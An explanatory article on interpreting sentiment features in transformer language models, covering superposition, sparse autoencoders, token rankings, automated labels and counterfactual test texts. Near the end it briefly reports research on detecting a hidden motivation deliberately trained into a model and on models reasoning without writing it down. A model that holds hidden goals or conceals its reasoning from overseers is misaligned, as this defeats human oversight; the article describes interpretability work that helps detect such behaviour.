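# Interpreting sentiment features in transformer language models from their top-activating tokens

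## What a sentiment feature in a transformer is

A sentiment feature is a quantity inside a language model whose value varies with how favourable or unfavourable a text is. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, usually identify such a feature by running the model over a large body of text and listing the words where the quantity is highest. If "superb" and "dreadful" head the list, they label the feature "sentiment". Whether the label is right depends on what kind of quantity the feature is, and on which of several things one means by sentiment.

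### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model estimates how likely each possible continuation of a text is. It processes the text as tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks, and predicts one token at a time. The GPT, Claude and Gemini models are transformers, which consist mainly of a stack of similar layers.

The model starts by replacing each token with a vector, a list of numbers with hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. At first, the vector for "terrible" is the same in every text, apart from an adjustment for its position. Each layer then changes the vector using an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position by itself. Both parts add their output to the vector already there, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original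 token vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this sum the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula converts the logits into probabilities.

Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "not a terrible film", the vector at "terrible", and any feature activation computed from it, can therefore reflect the word "not", but can't reflect "film" or anything after it. The model can represent the sentiment of the whole sentence only near its end.

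### Features as directions

Write x for the vector at one token position. A direction d is another vector with the same number of entries, usually scaled to length 1, and the activation of the corresponding feature is the projection of x onto d:

a = d · x = d₁x₁ + d₂x₂ + … + dₙxₙ

For example, if d = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), then a = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2. The activation is large when x points strongly in the direction of d, zero when the two are at right angles, and negative when x points the opposite way. A single direction can therefore represent praise with positive activations and blame with negative ones. This way of reading a model assumes that it represents properties of the text as directions, so that x is roughly the sum of the directions of the properties present, each multiplied by its strength. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) stress in *Toy Models of Superposition* that this is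 a substantive claim about networks, though they consider it well supported.

A neuron is a unit inside an MLP that takes a weighted sum of the entries of the residual stream and applies a nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each neuron corresponds to a direction d in the space of neuron activations, with a 1 in that neuron's entry and zeros everywhere else. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which is some reason to expect single neurons to be meaningful. There is no such reason to expect single entries of the residual stream to be meaningful, because one could rotate its axes and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers who work in the residual stream therefore have to find d in some other way.

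### Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

Many neurons have no single meaning and are usually called polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *nearly* right angles grows exponentially with n. Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained very small networks on artificial data and found that they packed in extra features this way when each feature was rarely present. The cost is interference. If x = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, then reading off the first feature gives

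d₁ · x = f₁ + (d₁ · d₂) f₂ + (d₁ · d₃) f₃ + …

The first term is the signal, and the rest is cross-talk from other features. For example, if a feature unrelated to sentiment has an overlap of 0.1 with a sentiment direction and is active at a strength of 20, it adds 2 to the sentiment reading.

Superposition works as long as features seldom occur together. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has an overlap of −½. If only the first feature is present, with strength t, the three readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2, and a ReLU removes the two false ones. If all three are present equally, their directions cancel to the zero vector, which no method can distinguish from an empty input.

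Neurons can also become polysemantic in ways other than superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if features lie along directions at right angles to each other, but those directions are rotated away from the neuron axes, every neuron responds to several features even though the features don't overlap. Bricken and colleagues describe a third cause, the training objective. They consider one on/off neuron and four equally common features, with exactly one feature present at a time. The prediction error is lower if the neuron responds to two of the features (ln 2, about 0.69) than if it responds to only one (¾ ln 3, about 0.82).

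### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train on the activations of a finished model in the hope of undoing this mixing. It maps an activation vector x to a much longer list of numbers f, and then back to an approximation x̂ of the original:

f = ReLU(W_e x + b_e)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here W_e and W_d are matrices, and b_e and b_d are constant offsets. Each entry of f is the activation of one latent. For latent i, the SAE projects x onto row i of W_e, shifts the result by an offset and cuts it off at zero. Column i of W_d is the direction that the latent contributes to the reconstruction. Training looks for the matrices and offsets that minimise

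L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term penalises reconstruction error, and the second penalises total activity, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token. λ sets the balance between them. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. Later designs often change the second term. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes one variant that drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest latents for each token.

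Because of the ReLU, a latent's activation is either zero or positive, so it cannot represent praise with positive values and blame with negative ones, as a direction can.

L also has no term that refers to meaning, so Shi and colleagues keep the word "latent". The method still has to establish whether a latent matches any feature of the model. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) are optimistic about SAEs on the whole, but they list known failures, including latents that split one feature into several and latents that capture statistical artefacts.

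### Four meanings of "sentiment"

One invented film review is enough to separate four things that the word covers:

> Not a terrible film. The murders are horrifying, the trial left me furious, and I quite liked it.

*Word polarity* is a word's rating in a sentiment lexicon, a list of words that people have rated from negative to positive. "Terrible", "murders", "horrifying" and "furious" are negative and only "liked" is positive, so a simple count would class the review as hostile.

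*Polarity in context* is mildly positive. The "not" negates "terrible", the horror is part of the plot, and the writer's opinion of the film comes in the last four words.

*Intensity* is the strength of an expression, whatever its polarity. "Horrifying" and "furious" are strong, and "quite liked" is weak. "Superb" would rank with "horrifying" in intensity, although their scores in a polarity lexicon are far apart.

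An *emotion* is more specific than any of these. "Furious," "terrible" and "horrifying" are all negative, but only "furious" expresses anger. The anger in this review is aimed at a fictional court and is not a criticism of the film.

A passage can be positive or negative in context without containing any word from a sentiment lexicon. In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) quote a review that their classifiers got wrong. The review contains no obvious sentiment word, and likens a film to the result of throwing Orwell, Kafka, George Lucas and a few others into a blender.

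The size of an activation is also ambiguous. Beckmann and Queloz argue that for a property with degrees, such as loudness, a larger activation tends to mean more of the property. For many other features, they argue, it means only that the text is clearer evidence of the property. If a feature peaks at "horrifying", the peak could reflect how negative the word is or just how clearly negative it is.

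### The sentiment neuron of 2017

The best-known early sentiment feature comes from a recurrent network, an older kind of network that processes text one step at a time and carries a single internal state forward. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained one with a 4,096-unit state to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then fitted a probe, a simple classifier that learns to read a property from a model's activations, to predict whether a review is positive. Their fitting method drives unneeded weights to zero, and OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the probe used surprisingly few units. A threshold on the final value of just one of these units classified IMDB film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, against 92.88% for a probe on all 4,096. Radford and colleagues inferred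 that this unit held almost everything the model retained about sentiment.

The unit's value jumped at words such as "best" and "horrendous", but it responded to more than strong words. In the sentence "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", it moved in the negative direction after "lost" and then further at the end of the sentence, although "in the film" is neutral. Radford and colleagues also held the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. The reviews were positive at +1 and negative at −1, though some of the negative ones still contained praise.

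Two years later, Donnelly and Roegiest trained new probes on the same network, using four sets of reviews. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and MR contain short film reviews, CR contains product reviews, and IMDB contains much longer reviews. Some probes could use every unit, some could use every unit except the sentiment neuron, and some could use only the sentiment neuron.

| Units available to the probe | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
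|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment neuron alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the neuron never lowered accuracy by as much as one percentage point, and accuracy on SST rose slightly. The other 4,095 units evidently hold most of the same information, even though the 2017 comparison had shown that they add little once the neuron is included. Donnelly and Roegiest also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and found that most sets beat the sentiment neuron on SST. Comparing 100 units with one is uneven, but the result confirms that information about sentiment is spread widely across the network.

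They also tested the network's whole final state by appending the word "Wonderful" to every test review. Accuracy on SST fell from 91.76% to 52.17%, close to chance. On IMDB, one extra word had little effect, but ten lowered accuracy to 50.30%. A few strong words at the end could therefore outweigh whatever the final state recorded about the review as a whole. They concluded that neuron-based representations call for caution and that an interpretable neuron doesn't guarantee a good classifier.

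The deletion experiment removed the neuron from the probe but left the language model unchanged, so it can help locate the information but can't show whether the model uses it. Ferrando and colleagues note that this limit applies to probes in general, since high accuracy shows a correlation between activations and labels, and the model may ignore what the probe finds. To test whether the model uses a feature, researchers change activations while the model runs. Ablation sets the feature's contribution to zero or to its average to see how the output changes. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one the model had on a different input. Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model generates text, which is similar to holding the 2017 neuron at a fixed value. Tigges and colleagues have since used such interventions on a single sentiment direction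 in the residual stream of transformers, and other researchers have looked for directions that represent particular emotions.

Shi and colleagues rank claims about a feature by strength. The weakest is that a property can be recovered from the activations. A stronger claim is that changing the feature changes behaviour through the expected route. The strongest is an account that correctly predicts the effects of changes it was not fitted to. Making a list of top words requires only a record of where an activation was high, without labelled reviews or any intervention on the model. What claims about a feature can such a list support?

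## How top-activating tokens are collected and turned into a label

A list of top-activating tokens reduces thousands or millions of activations to a few words. To make the list, researchers choose a body of text and a way to score each token, and different choices can put different tokens at the top for the same feature. A person or a language model then summarizes the list in a short label, which involves some guesswork.

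### Running the model over a corpus

The procedure starts with a corpus, a large body of text cut into passages. Neuronpedia, a public website with pages for individual features of many open models, used 24,576 passages of 128 tokens for one latent in GPT-2 Small. These passages total about 3.1 million tokens and come from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. For a latent in Google's Gemma 3, it used 238,145 passages of 512 tokens from people's conversations with chatbots.

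A token that never occurs in the corpus can't appear in the list, so film reviews and chatbot conversations may give quite different lists for one feature. Passage length also matters, because each token can attend only to earlier tokens in its own passage. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, used passages of 64 tokens to test whether certain SAE latents respond to reasoning or just to the words that usually accompany it. That is long enough to show how "not" affects the activation at "terrible", but too short to contain most reviews.

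The model then processes every passage, and the researchers record the feature's activation a(x, j) at each position j of each passage x. If the feature is a direction in the residual stream, a(x, j) can be negative, and the tokens with the most negative values need a separate list. If praise is at the positive end and blame at the negative end, for example, "dreadful" would be at the bottom of the ranking, and someone who looks only at the top would miss it.

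If the feature is an SAE latent, a(x, j) is zero at almost every position. Neuronpedia reports each latent's density, which is the share of positions where it is active. The GPT-2 latent above has a density of 0.071%, so it is active at about 2,200 of the 3.1 million positions, and a list of ten or twenty tokens summarizes those 2,200.

### Scoring each token

The next step is to group the positions by token and give each token a score. Ma and colleagues use the mean. If token t occurs n_t times in the corpus, its score is

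ā(t) = (1/n_t) Σ a(x, j)

where the sum runs over all the positions at which t occurs, including those where the activation is zero. They then rank the tokens from the highest mean to the lowest.

This ranking lists tokens, which often differ from words. "Superb" and "superb" are usually separate entries. If "dreadful" is split into "dread" and "ful", a feature that responds to the whole word can become active only at "ful", because the vector at "dread" doesn't depend on later tokens. The list would then contain "ful", which means little by itself.

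Ranking short sequences helps with this. For a pair of tokens, s followed by t, the mean is

ā(s, t) = (1/n_st) Σ a(x, j)

where n_st is the number of times the pair occurs, and the sum runs over the positions j where t occurs with s just before it. This version uses the activation at the last token of the pair, the only position where the vector can reflect both. The formula for three tokens works the same way.

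Sequences need a minimum count. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion pairs, so most pairs in any corpus are rare, and the mean for a pair that occurs once is a single activation. Ma and colleagues keep only pairs that occur at least three times and triples that occur at least twice. These thresholds are low, and a mean over two or three occurrences still depends heavily on the particular passages.

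### One feature, three rankings

An invented example shows how much the choice of score can matter. Suppose a feature has the following activations on four tokens, and is zero on all others:

| Token | Occurrences | Mean | Maximum | Total | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "superb" | 4 | 9 | 10 | 36 | 2.3% |
| "great" | 200 | 3 | 11 | 600 | 37.8% |
| "not" | 300 | 0.5 | 4 | 150 | 9.5% |
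| comma | 2,000 | 0.4 | 5 | 800 | 50.4% |

Ranking the tokens by mean activation gives the order "superb", "great", "not", and the comma. Ranking them by maximum activation gives "great", "superb", the comma, and "not". Ranking them by total activation gives the comma, "great", "not", and "superb". The mean puts "superb" first and the comma last, although commas account for about half of the feature's activation and "superb" for about one fortieth.

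The mean estimates how active the feature will be the next time a token occurs. It is a poor estimate for rare tokens, since all four occurrences of "superb" could come from one enthusiastic review. A minimum count of five would remove "superb" from the list. The maximum depends on a single occurrence, and it favours common tokens, because a token that occurs 200 times, like "great", is more likely to appear in an extreme context than one that occurs four times. The total favours common tokens even more, so a list of totals can fill up with punctuation and words like "the" even when the feature has little to do with either.

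The comma's low mean of 0.4 could also come from an activation of 0.4 at every comma, which might be no more than interference from other features. Or it could come from a fairly strong activation of 5 at 160 commas, perhaps those that end a clause of praise, and zero at the other 1,840. The second case is realistic because the vector at a comma can contain information about the words before it. Researchers would want to check for it before naming the feature after "superb".

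Listing pairs of tokens can show effects of context that a list of single tokens misses. Suppose that the feature's mean activation is 3 over the 200 occurrences of "great", but 1 over the 20 that directly follow "not" and about 3.2 over the other 180. The list of single tokens shows only the overall mean, while a list of pairs would show that "not" lowers the activation at "great".

Many researchers rank passages as well as tokens. Ma and colleagues score a passage by its highest activation, partly because this makes the score less sensitive to length and to repeated words. Researchers usually display the top passages with the active tokens shaded, so readers can see whether "great" occurred in "a great film" or in "Great Britain", which a list of tokens alone doesn't show. But the passages are still selected by their highest activation. In the example above, the top passages would all be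 selected because of "great" or "superb", and the comma would appear only when it happened to be nearby.

### How much of the activation the list covers

Two numbers describe how a feature's activation is spread over the vocabulary. Write A(t) for the total activation on token t. The token concentration score that Ma and colleagues use is the share of all activation that falls on the 30 most activating tokens:

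C₃₀ = (sum of A(t) over the top 30 tokens) / (sum of A(t) over all tokens)

A score of 0.9 means that the top 30 tokens account for 90% of the feature's activation in that corpus. At a score of 0.1, the list leaves out 90% of the activation. The score depends on whether one ranks tokens by mean or total activation. In the invented example, the top two tokens by mean account for 40% of the activation, and the top two by total account for 88%.

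The other number, normalised entropy, takes the whole distribution into account. Let p(t) be token t's share of the total activation, and let V be the number of different tokens. The usual definition is

H = −Σ p(t) ln p(t) / ln V

H is 0 if all the activation falls on one token, and 1 if it is spread equally over all the tokens. For the four tokens above, H is about 0.74.

Ma and colleagues calculated both measures for SAE latents in every layer of a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters, using worked solutions to hard mathematics problems as the corpus. Latents in the middle layers had lower concentration and higher entropy than those in early or late layers, and the pattern was similar in other models. Ma and colleagues infer that latents in the middle layers rely less on specific tokens, so they looked for reasoning features there. However, a low concentration score is weak evidence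 that a feature has an abstract meaning, because a feature that responds to many unrelated words would also score low. The score is more useful for judging how well the top tokens represent the feature. If C₃₀ is low, a label derived from the top 30 tokens describes only a small part of what the feature does.

### Labels written by people

The simplest way to label a feature is to read the top-activating tokens in context and look for what they have in common. Most early work relied on this method. It lets a person go back to the data, look at weaker activations and revise the label, but it is slow, and a single SAE can have tens of thousands of latents.

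People can also pick the wrong common element. One widely cited neuron in an image model responds to fox faces and car fronts, and researchers long treated it as having two unrelated meanings. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, reinterpreted it in October 2026 as a detector of pointy objects. It also responds to cats' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Foxes and cars were already at the top of the list, but Cammarata needed more examples, including some that left the neuron inactive, to find a better description. "Superb" and "dreadful" could mislead a reader in the same way, because they have more than one thing in common.

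### Labels written by language models

In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they took a few of the passages where it was most active and wrote out each token followed by its activation. They converted the activations to whole numbers from 0 to 10, with 10 for the highest value observed for that neuron and 0 for anything negative. If a neuron was active on only a few tokens in a passage, they listed those tokens again without the rest of the passage. The prompt also included worked examples showing other neurons' tokens and activations with finished labels.

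Converting the activations to whole numbers makes the pairs easier to read but removes weak activations. In the invented example, the highest activation is 11, so an activation of 9 at "superb" becomes 8, and one of 0.4 at a comma becomes 0. If every comma has an activation close to the average for commas, the conversion removes half of the feature's total activation before the pairs are given to GPT-4.

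The instructions also influence the label. Bills and colleagues told GPT-4 that each neuron looks for some particular thing and that a higher number means a stronger match, and asked it to summarise that thing in one sentence without listing words. These instructions are sensible for producing a short, readable label, but they assume that the neuron has a single meaning, and they rule out the most cautious description of many features, which is the list of words itself. Given "superb", "great" and "wonderful", a model told not to list words will almost inevitably write something like "positive sentiment".

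Bills and colleagues tested their labels by checking how well a model could predict a neuron's activations from the label alone. Most labels did badly. According to Hindustan Times, Cammarata interpreted only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023, and now estimates, using modern AI tools, that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have just one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a much larger model, thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, a term that reflects listing a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. The same post warns against comparing 1.7% and 90% directly. But the 1.7% and 70% figures are both for GPT-2 XL, so the difference between them must come from the methods and the standard of success. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind doubts that such labels can be guaranteed to fully describe what a neuron does.

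More recent explainers receive more information. Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a latent's top tokens, several passages where the latent was highly active, and the activation at each token of those passages, and asked it for a hypothesis about the pattern. They then had the model write new texts that might refute this initial hypothesis.

### Adding the tokens that a feature promotes

An explainer can also use information about how a latent affects the model's output. Multiplying the latent's direction d by the matrix that produces the logits estimates how much the latent raises or lowers the logit of each token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest estimates are the ones the latent promotes. The calculation needs no corpus, but it leaves out whatever later layers do with the latent's contribution.

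In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) look for neurons that are useful for safety work by considering both what activates each neuron and what it contributes to the output. They use top-activating passages, automated descriptions and a readout of each neuron's output. The neurons they chose generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A rough description can therefore be good enough for picking out useful features, even if it doesn't describe them fully.

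### What the labels look like in practice

Neuronpedia shows both the label and the promoted tokens for each latent. It has several latents with sentiment labels:

| Model and location | Label | Model that wrote the label | Density | Most promoted tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, residual stream, layer 8 | "strong positive or negative sentiment towards a product or experience" (shortened) | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.071% | "afford", "muster", "cope" |
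| GPT-2 Small, attention, layer 5 | "negative sentiments and language" | GPT-4o mini | 0.014% | "accompan", "ensity", "ileged" |
| Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream, layer 12 | "positive and negative sentiments towards experiences or products" | GPT-4o mini | 0.224% | "engo", "Mix", ".registry" |
| Gemma 3 27B, residual stream, layer 31 | "sentiment analysis" | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.129% | the Chinese word for "or", the Chinese list comma |

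Neuronpedia tags the GPT-2 and Llama labels as generated from OpenAI's token–activation pairs. The Gemma label's tag refers to both activations and logits, which suggests that the explainer was also given the promoted tokens.

All four labels are coarse and mostly don't distinguish between word polarity, polarity in context, intensity and emotion. Neuronpedia's labels for the Llama latent and the GPT-2 latent in layer 8 each cover both positive and negative sentiment. An SAE latent has no negative activations, so if it activates for both praise and blame, its activation alone doesn't show which one is present. At best, such a latent would show that a text expresses an opinion, or expresses it strongly. Someone searching Neuronpedia for "sentiment" to find a measure of polarity could easily pick the wrong latent.

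Neuronpedia labels the layer 5 latent "negative sentiments and language". The label has a definite polarity, but it could refer to criticism, swearing, unhappy events or grammatical negation. The latent's promoted tokens do little to narrow this down, since the top ten include "Boredom" but also "church", "Enlarge" and several word fragments.

"Sentiment analysis" names a task, so the label could mean that the Gemma latent responds to opinions or to requests to classify them. Both probably occur in a corpus of chatbot conversations. The latent is active on about one token in 24, or some 5 million positions in the corpus, so a narrow reading is unlikely. No two-word label could summarise so many positions very precisely. The tokens the latent promotes, which include a word for "or" and a punctuation mark, have no obvious connection with sentiment.

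### Graphs instead of lists

A ranked list also discards the relations between tokens. It can contain "not" and "terrible" without showing whether they ever occurred together. Fernandez-Boullon, Magarinos-Docampo and Perez-Robles (2026), in *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs*, replace the list with a graph, a set of points joined by lines. For each latent, they find positions where the activation is above a threshold and collect the tokens in a window around each one. The 30 most frequent tokens in these windows become the points of the graph. A line joins two tokens if they appear together in at least three windows, and its weight is the number of windows they share. The points include neighbours of the active token, so "film" could be in the graph even if the latent is never active on it.

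They built such graphs for 2,048 latents in layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, using about 79,000 tokens of artificial text that included computer code, e-mail headers and short passages in Japanese. They then sorted the latents into ten clusters by the similarity of their graphs. To evaluate the clusters, they classed each latent by whether its top tokens were mainly letters, digits or punctuation, and measured purity, the share of latents that belong to the most common class in their cluster. Overall purity was 0.760 for clusters based on the graphs and 0.754 for clusters based on the latents' directions. Clusters based on simple counts of the top tokens had a higher purity, 0.854.

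The comparison favours the token counts, because the classes come from the top tokens. Even so, it gives little reason to prefer graphs for sorting latents, and Fernandez-Boullon and colleagues present graphs as a complement to lists. Their method of comparing graphs also poses a problem for sentiment. It uses how often tokens occur together and ignores which tokens they are, so it could treat a latent for praise and a latent for blame as near duplicates. A researcher who reads one latent's graph directly would avoid this problem, and could see whether "terrible" tends to occur with "not".

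### Translating activations directly into text

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train a language model to describe an activation vector in words, a newer method that needs no ranking of tokens. They start with copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer, takes a vector from the residual stream and writes a text about it. Another, the reconstructor, produces an estimate of the original vector from this text alone. Training rewards the pair for making the estimate as close as possible to the original. The setup resembles an SAE, with ordinary text in place of the list of latent activations.

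A verbalizer's output describes one vector at one position, whereas a label should describe one feature across all texts. For the vector at the end of the review in the earlier example, a verbalizer might output that the text is a mildly favourable film review. That would be evidence that the vector contains this information, but it would not show which direction or latent carries it. Labelling a particular feature would still require comparing many positions where the feature is active with others where it is not.

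Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions became more informative during training in three Claude models, although the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being interpretable or faithful. There is also some evidence that the descriptions are useful. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an automated investigator had to discover a hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a model, without access to the training data they used. It succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in fewer than 3% with other tools.

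The descriptions can also be false. In one of Anthropic's examples, a description quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that did not contain it. Anyone can catch this kind of error by reading the text, but a false statement about the model's internal processing is much harder to detect. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across descriptions and try to confirm them by independent methods. The verbalizer also generates hundreds of tokens for every vector, which makes it impractical to describe every position in a long text, let alone the millions of positions behind a Neuronpedia page.

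Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into interpretable components, and towards work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only a model's output may catch fewer problems. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

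## What a list of strong words can mean, and how altered text tells the readings apart

Suppose a latent's top-activating tokens are "superb", "brilliant", "magnificent", "wonderful" and "terrific". "Positive sentiment" is the natural label, but at least five other descriptions fit the list just as well. These descriptions imply different activations on other texts, such as a sentence that contains "superb" but praises nothing, so researchers can choose between them by writing such texts and measuring the latent's activation.

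### Six readings of one list

The latent may detect those words and nothing else. GPT-2 Small has a latent that can't do much more than this. On Neuronpedia, GPT-3.5 Turbo's label for it is "positive adjectives describing something excellent or outstanding", while GPT-4o mini's refers to the term "brilliant" and its variations. The latent reads the residual stream before the first layer, where a vector depends only on the token and its position. Apart from any effect of position, its activation at "brilliant" must be the same in "a brilliant film" and "not a brilliant film". Even if it responds to several positive adjectives, it can't represent whether a text is favourable. The two models' labels also differ for a latent one layer later, where one is "positive adjectives describing quality or performance" and the other refers to instances of the word "excellent".

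A label can be too narrow as well as too broad. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) describes a neuron that seemed to detect horse racing until other researchers generated new contexts for it and found that it responded to racing in general.

People who label a latent "positive sentiment" usually mean that it tracks polarity and is active when the text is favourable. Strong words would then head the list because they are the clearest evidence of a favourable opinion. This reading requires a one-sided list, because a latent that responded to both "superb" and "dreadful" would not distinguish praise from blame.

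A third possibility is that the latent tracks intensity, since "superb" is a strong word as well as a positive one. A latent for intensity should also respond to "dreadful", so a list with only positive words counts against this reading if the corpus contained about as much strong criticism as strong praise. In a corpus of mostly enthusiastic reviews, a latent for intensity and a latent for positive sentiment could produce the same list.

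The idea that networks represent intensity separately is about ten years old. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) trained small recurrent networks to classify the sentiment of film reviews and plotted the values of a network's 60 units for each phrase. A few units had larger values when the phrase contained "a lot", "so much" or "incredibly". Sajjad and colleagues later called these units "intensification neurons" and noted that they are useful for classifying sentiment. The evidence is a visual pattern in a handful of phrases. The two examples that Sajjad and colleagues give, "I like this movie a lot" and "the movie is incredibly good", are also both positive. A unit that measured how positive a phrase is would have larger values for both, so to show that a unit measures intensity, one would also need to see its value increase for "incredibly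 bad".

A latent in GPT-2 Small is a clearer candidate for an intensity feature. Neuronpedia labels it "adverbs describing a high degree of intensity or extremity" and "the word 'extremely' in various contexts". The words it promotes include "valuable" and "informative" but also "wasteful" and "inefficient", so it doesn't favour one polarity, though it may detect only the word "extremely".

The list could also reflect a grammatical role. All five words are adjectives that express a judgement, and they often come before a noun, as in "a superb performance". The model has no access to the noun when it processes "superb", so a latent for this role would have to respond to signs that a noun is coming, such as the word "a" before the adjective.

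The latent may instead respond to a genre. Strong adjectives are common in reviews, and a latent that is active throughout reviews could activate most strongly on those adjectives. Neuronpedia labels one GPT-2 latent "descriptions and opinions of movies". The tokens it promotes include "Rating", "Overall", "enjoyment" and "reviewer", which suit a bad review as well as a good one.

Finally, the latent may help the model predict the next word, and be active at "superb" because of the words that tend to follow it. Neuronpedia has a latent in layer 5 of GPT-2 whose labels both describe positive adjectives, but the token it promotes most is "enough", which often follows an adjective, as in "good enough". This is only weak evidence, because the other promoted tokens, such as "hubs" and "nonetheless", don't fit this explanation or any other obvious one.

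### What each reading predicts

The table below gives the highest activation each reading predicts in each of six short texts. "Low" means zero for a latent, and zero or negative for a direction. The predictions are for the list of positive words above.

| Text | Those words only | Positive polarity in context | Intensity | Evaluative adjective before a noun | Review genre | Preparation for a particular noun |
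|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The film was superb" | high | high | high | low | high | low |
| "The film was not superb" | high | low | high | low | high | low |
| "The film was dreadful" | low | low | high | low | high | low |
| "She left early and asked for her money back" | low | low | low | low | unclear | low |
| "The word 'superb' has six letters" | high | low | unclear | low | low | low |
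| "an extremely large box" | low | low | high | unclear | low | unclear |

"The film was superb" checks that the latent works and also helps separate the readings. An adjective after "was" often ends the clause, so a latent that depends on an upcoming noun should be much less active here than in "a superb film". Low activation would be evidence against the label "positive sentiment".

The version with "not" tests whether the latent responds to the word or to the opinion. A detector of "superb" has the same activation with or without the negation, while the activation of a latent for polarity in context should fall, though not necessarily to the exact opposite of its value for "superb", because negation affects positive and negative words differently. Li and colleagues found that their networks placed "not good" near negative words, but also placed "not bad" nearer to negative words than to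 positive ones. The result also depends on the layer, since a model needs some processing to combine "not" with a later word. Researchers have measured how the effect of negation changes across layers.

Adding "not" can also activate features for negation itself. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) identifies one such latent in each of three models. The Gemma 3 4B latent responds to negation markers such as "not", the Llama 3.1 8B latent responds to the other words in a negated context, and the Qwen3.5 9B latent responds to both. If a latent is more active at "superb" when "not" comes before it, it may be responding to the negation and not to the adjective. Comparing activations token by token, as well as the highest value in each sentence, can help detect this.

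The sentence about the refund expresses a negative opinion without a strong word, so it is most useful for testing a latent whose list consists of words like "dreadful" and "awful". The polarity reading predicts that this latent will have a high activation on the sentence, and the word reading predicts a low one. For a latent with a list of positive words, both readings predict a low activation, so separating them requires a favourable sentence without strong words, such as "She stayed for the credits and booked to see it again".

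The sentence about letters contains the word but expresses no opinion. If the latent is just as active there as in real praise, it probably responds to the word. But the table doesn't show whether the latent detects only the five listed words or positive words in general, because either kind of latent would respond to "superb" in every context. Distinguishing them requires a positive word that isn't on the list, such as "delightful".

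The grammatical reading and the next-word reading also make the same predictions in every row. Removing the adjective is one way to separate them. "He has always had a" contains no evaluative adjective, but a noun such as "habit" or "reputation" could easily come next. A latent that helps predict those nouns may be active at "a", while a latent for evaluative adjectives should not be.

### Changing one thing at a time

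The refund sentence differs from "The film was superb" in every word, so a difference in activation between them could have many causes. A better comparison is "She left early and asked for her coat back". The two sentences and their activations are identical up to "her", so any difference must begin at "money" or "coat". That difference could still come from the topic of money, and testing this requires further pairs that mention money but in which nobody is dissatisfied.

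*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) applies this approach to emotion with 192 short stories that suggest an emotion through events alone, without naming it. Each story has a neutral counterpart with the same characters and setting. In one pair, a father looks at a statement of his daughter's college fund. His brother has secretly emptied the account in the emotional version, while the balance has grown by 4% in the neutral one. Another 48 stories have milder emotions, and 48 more vividly describe things like a lathe cutting brass, to check whether a feature responds to emotion or just to detailed writing.

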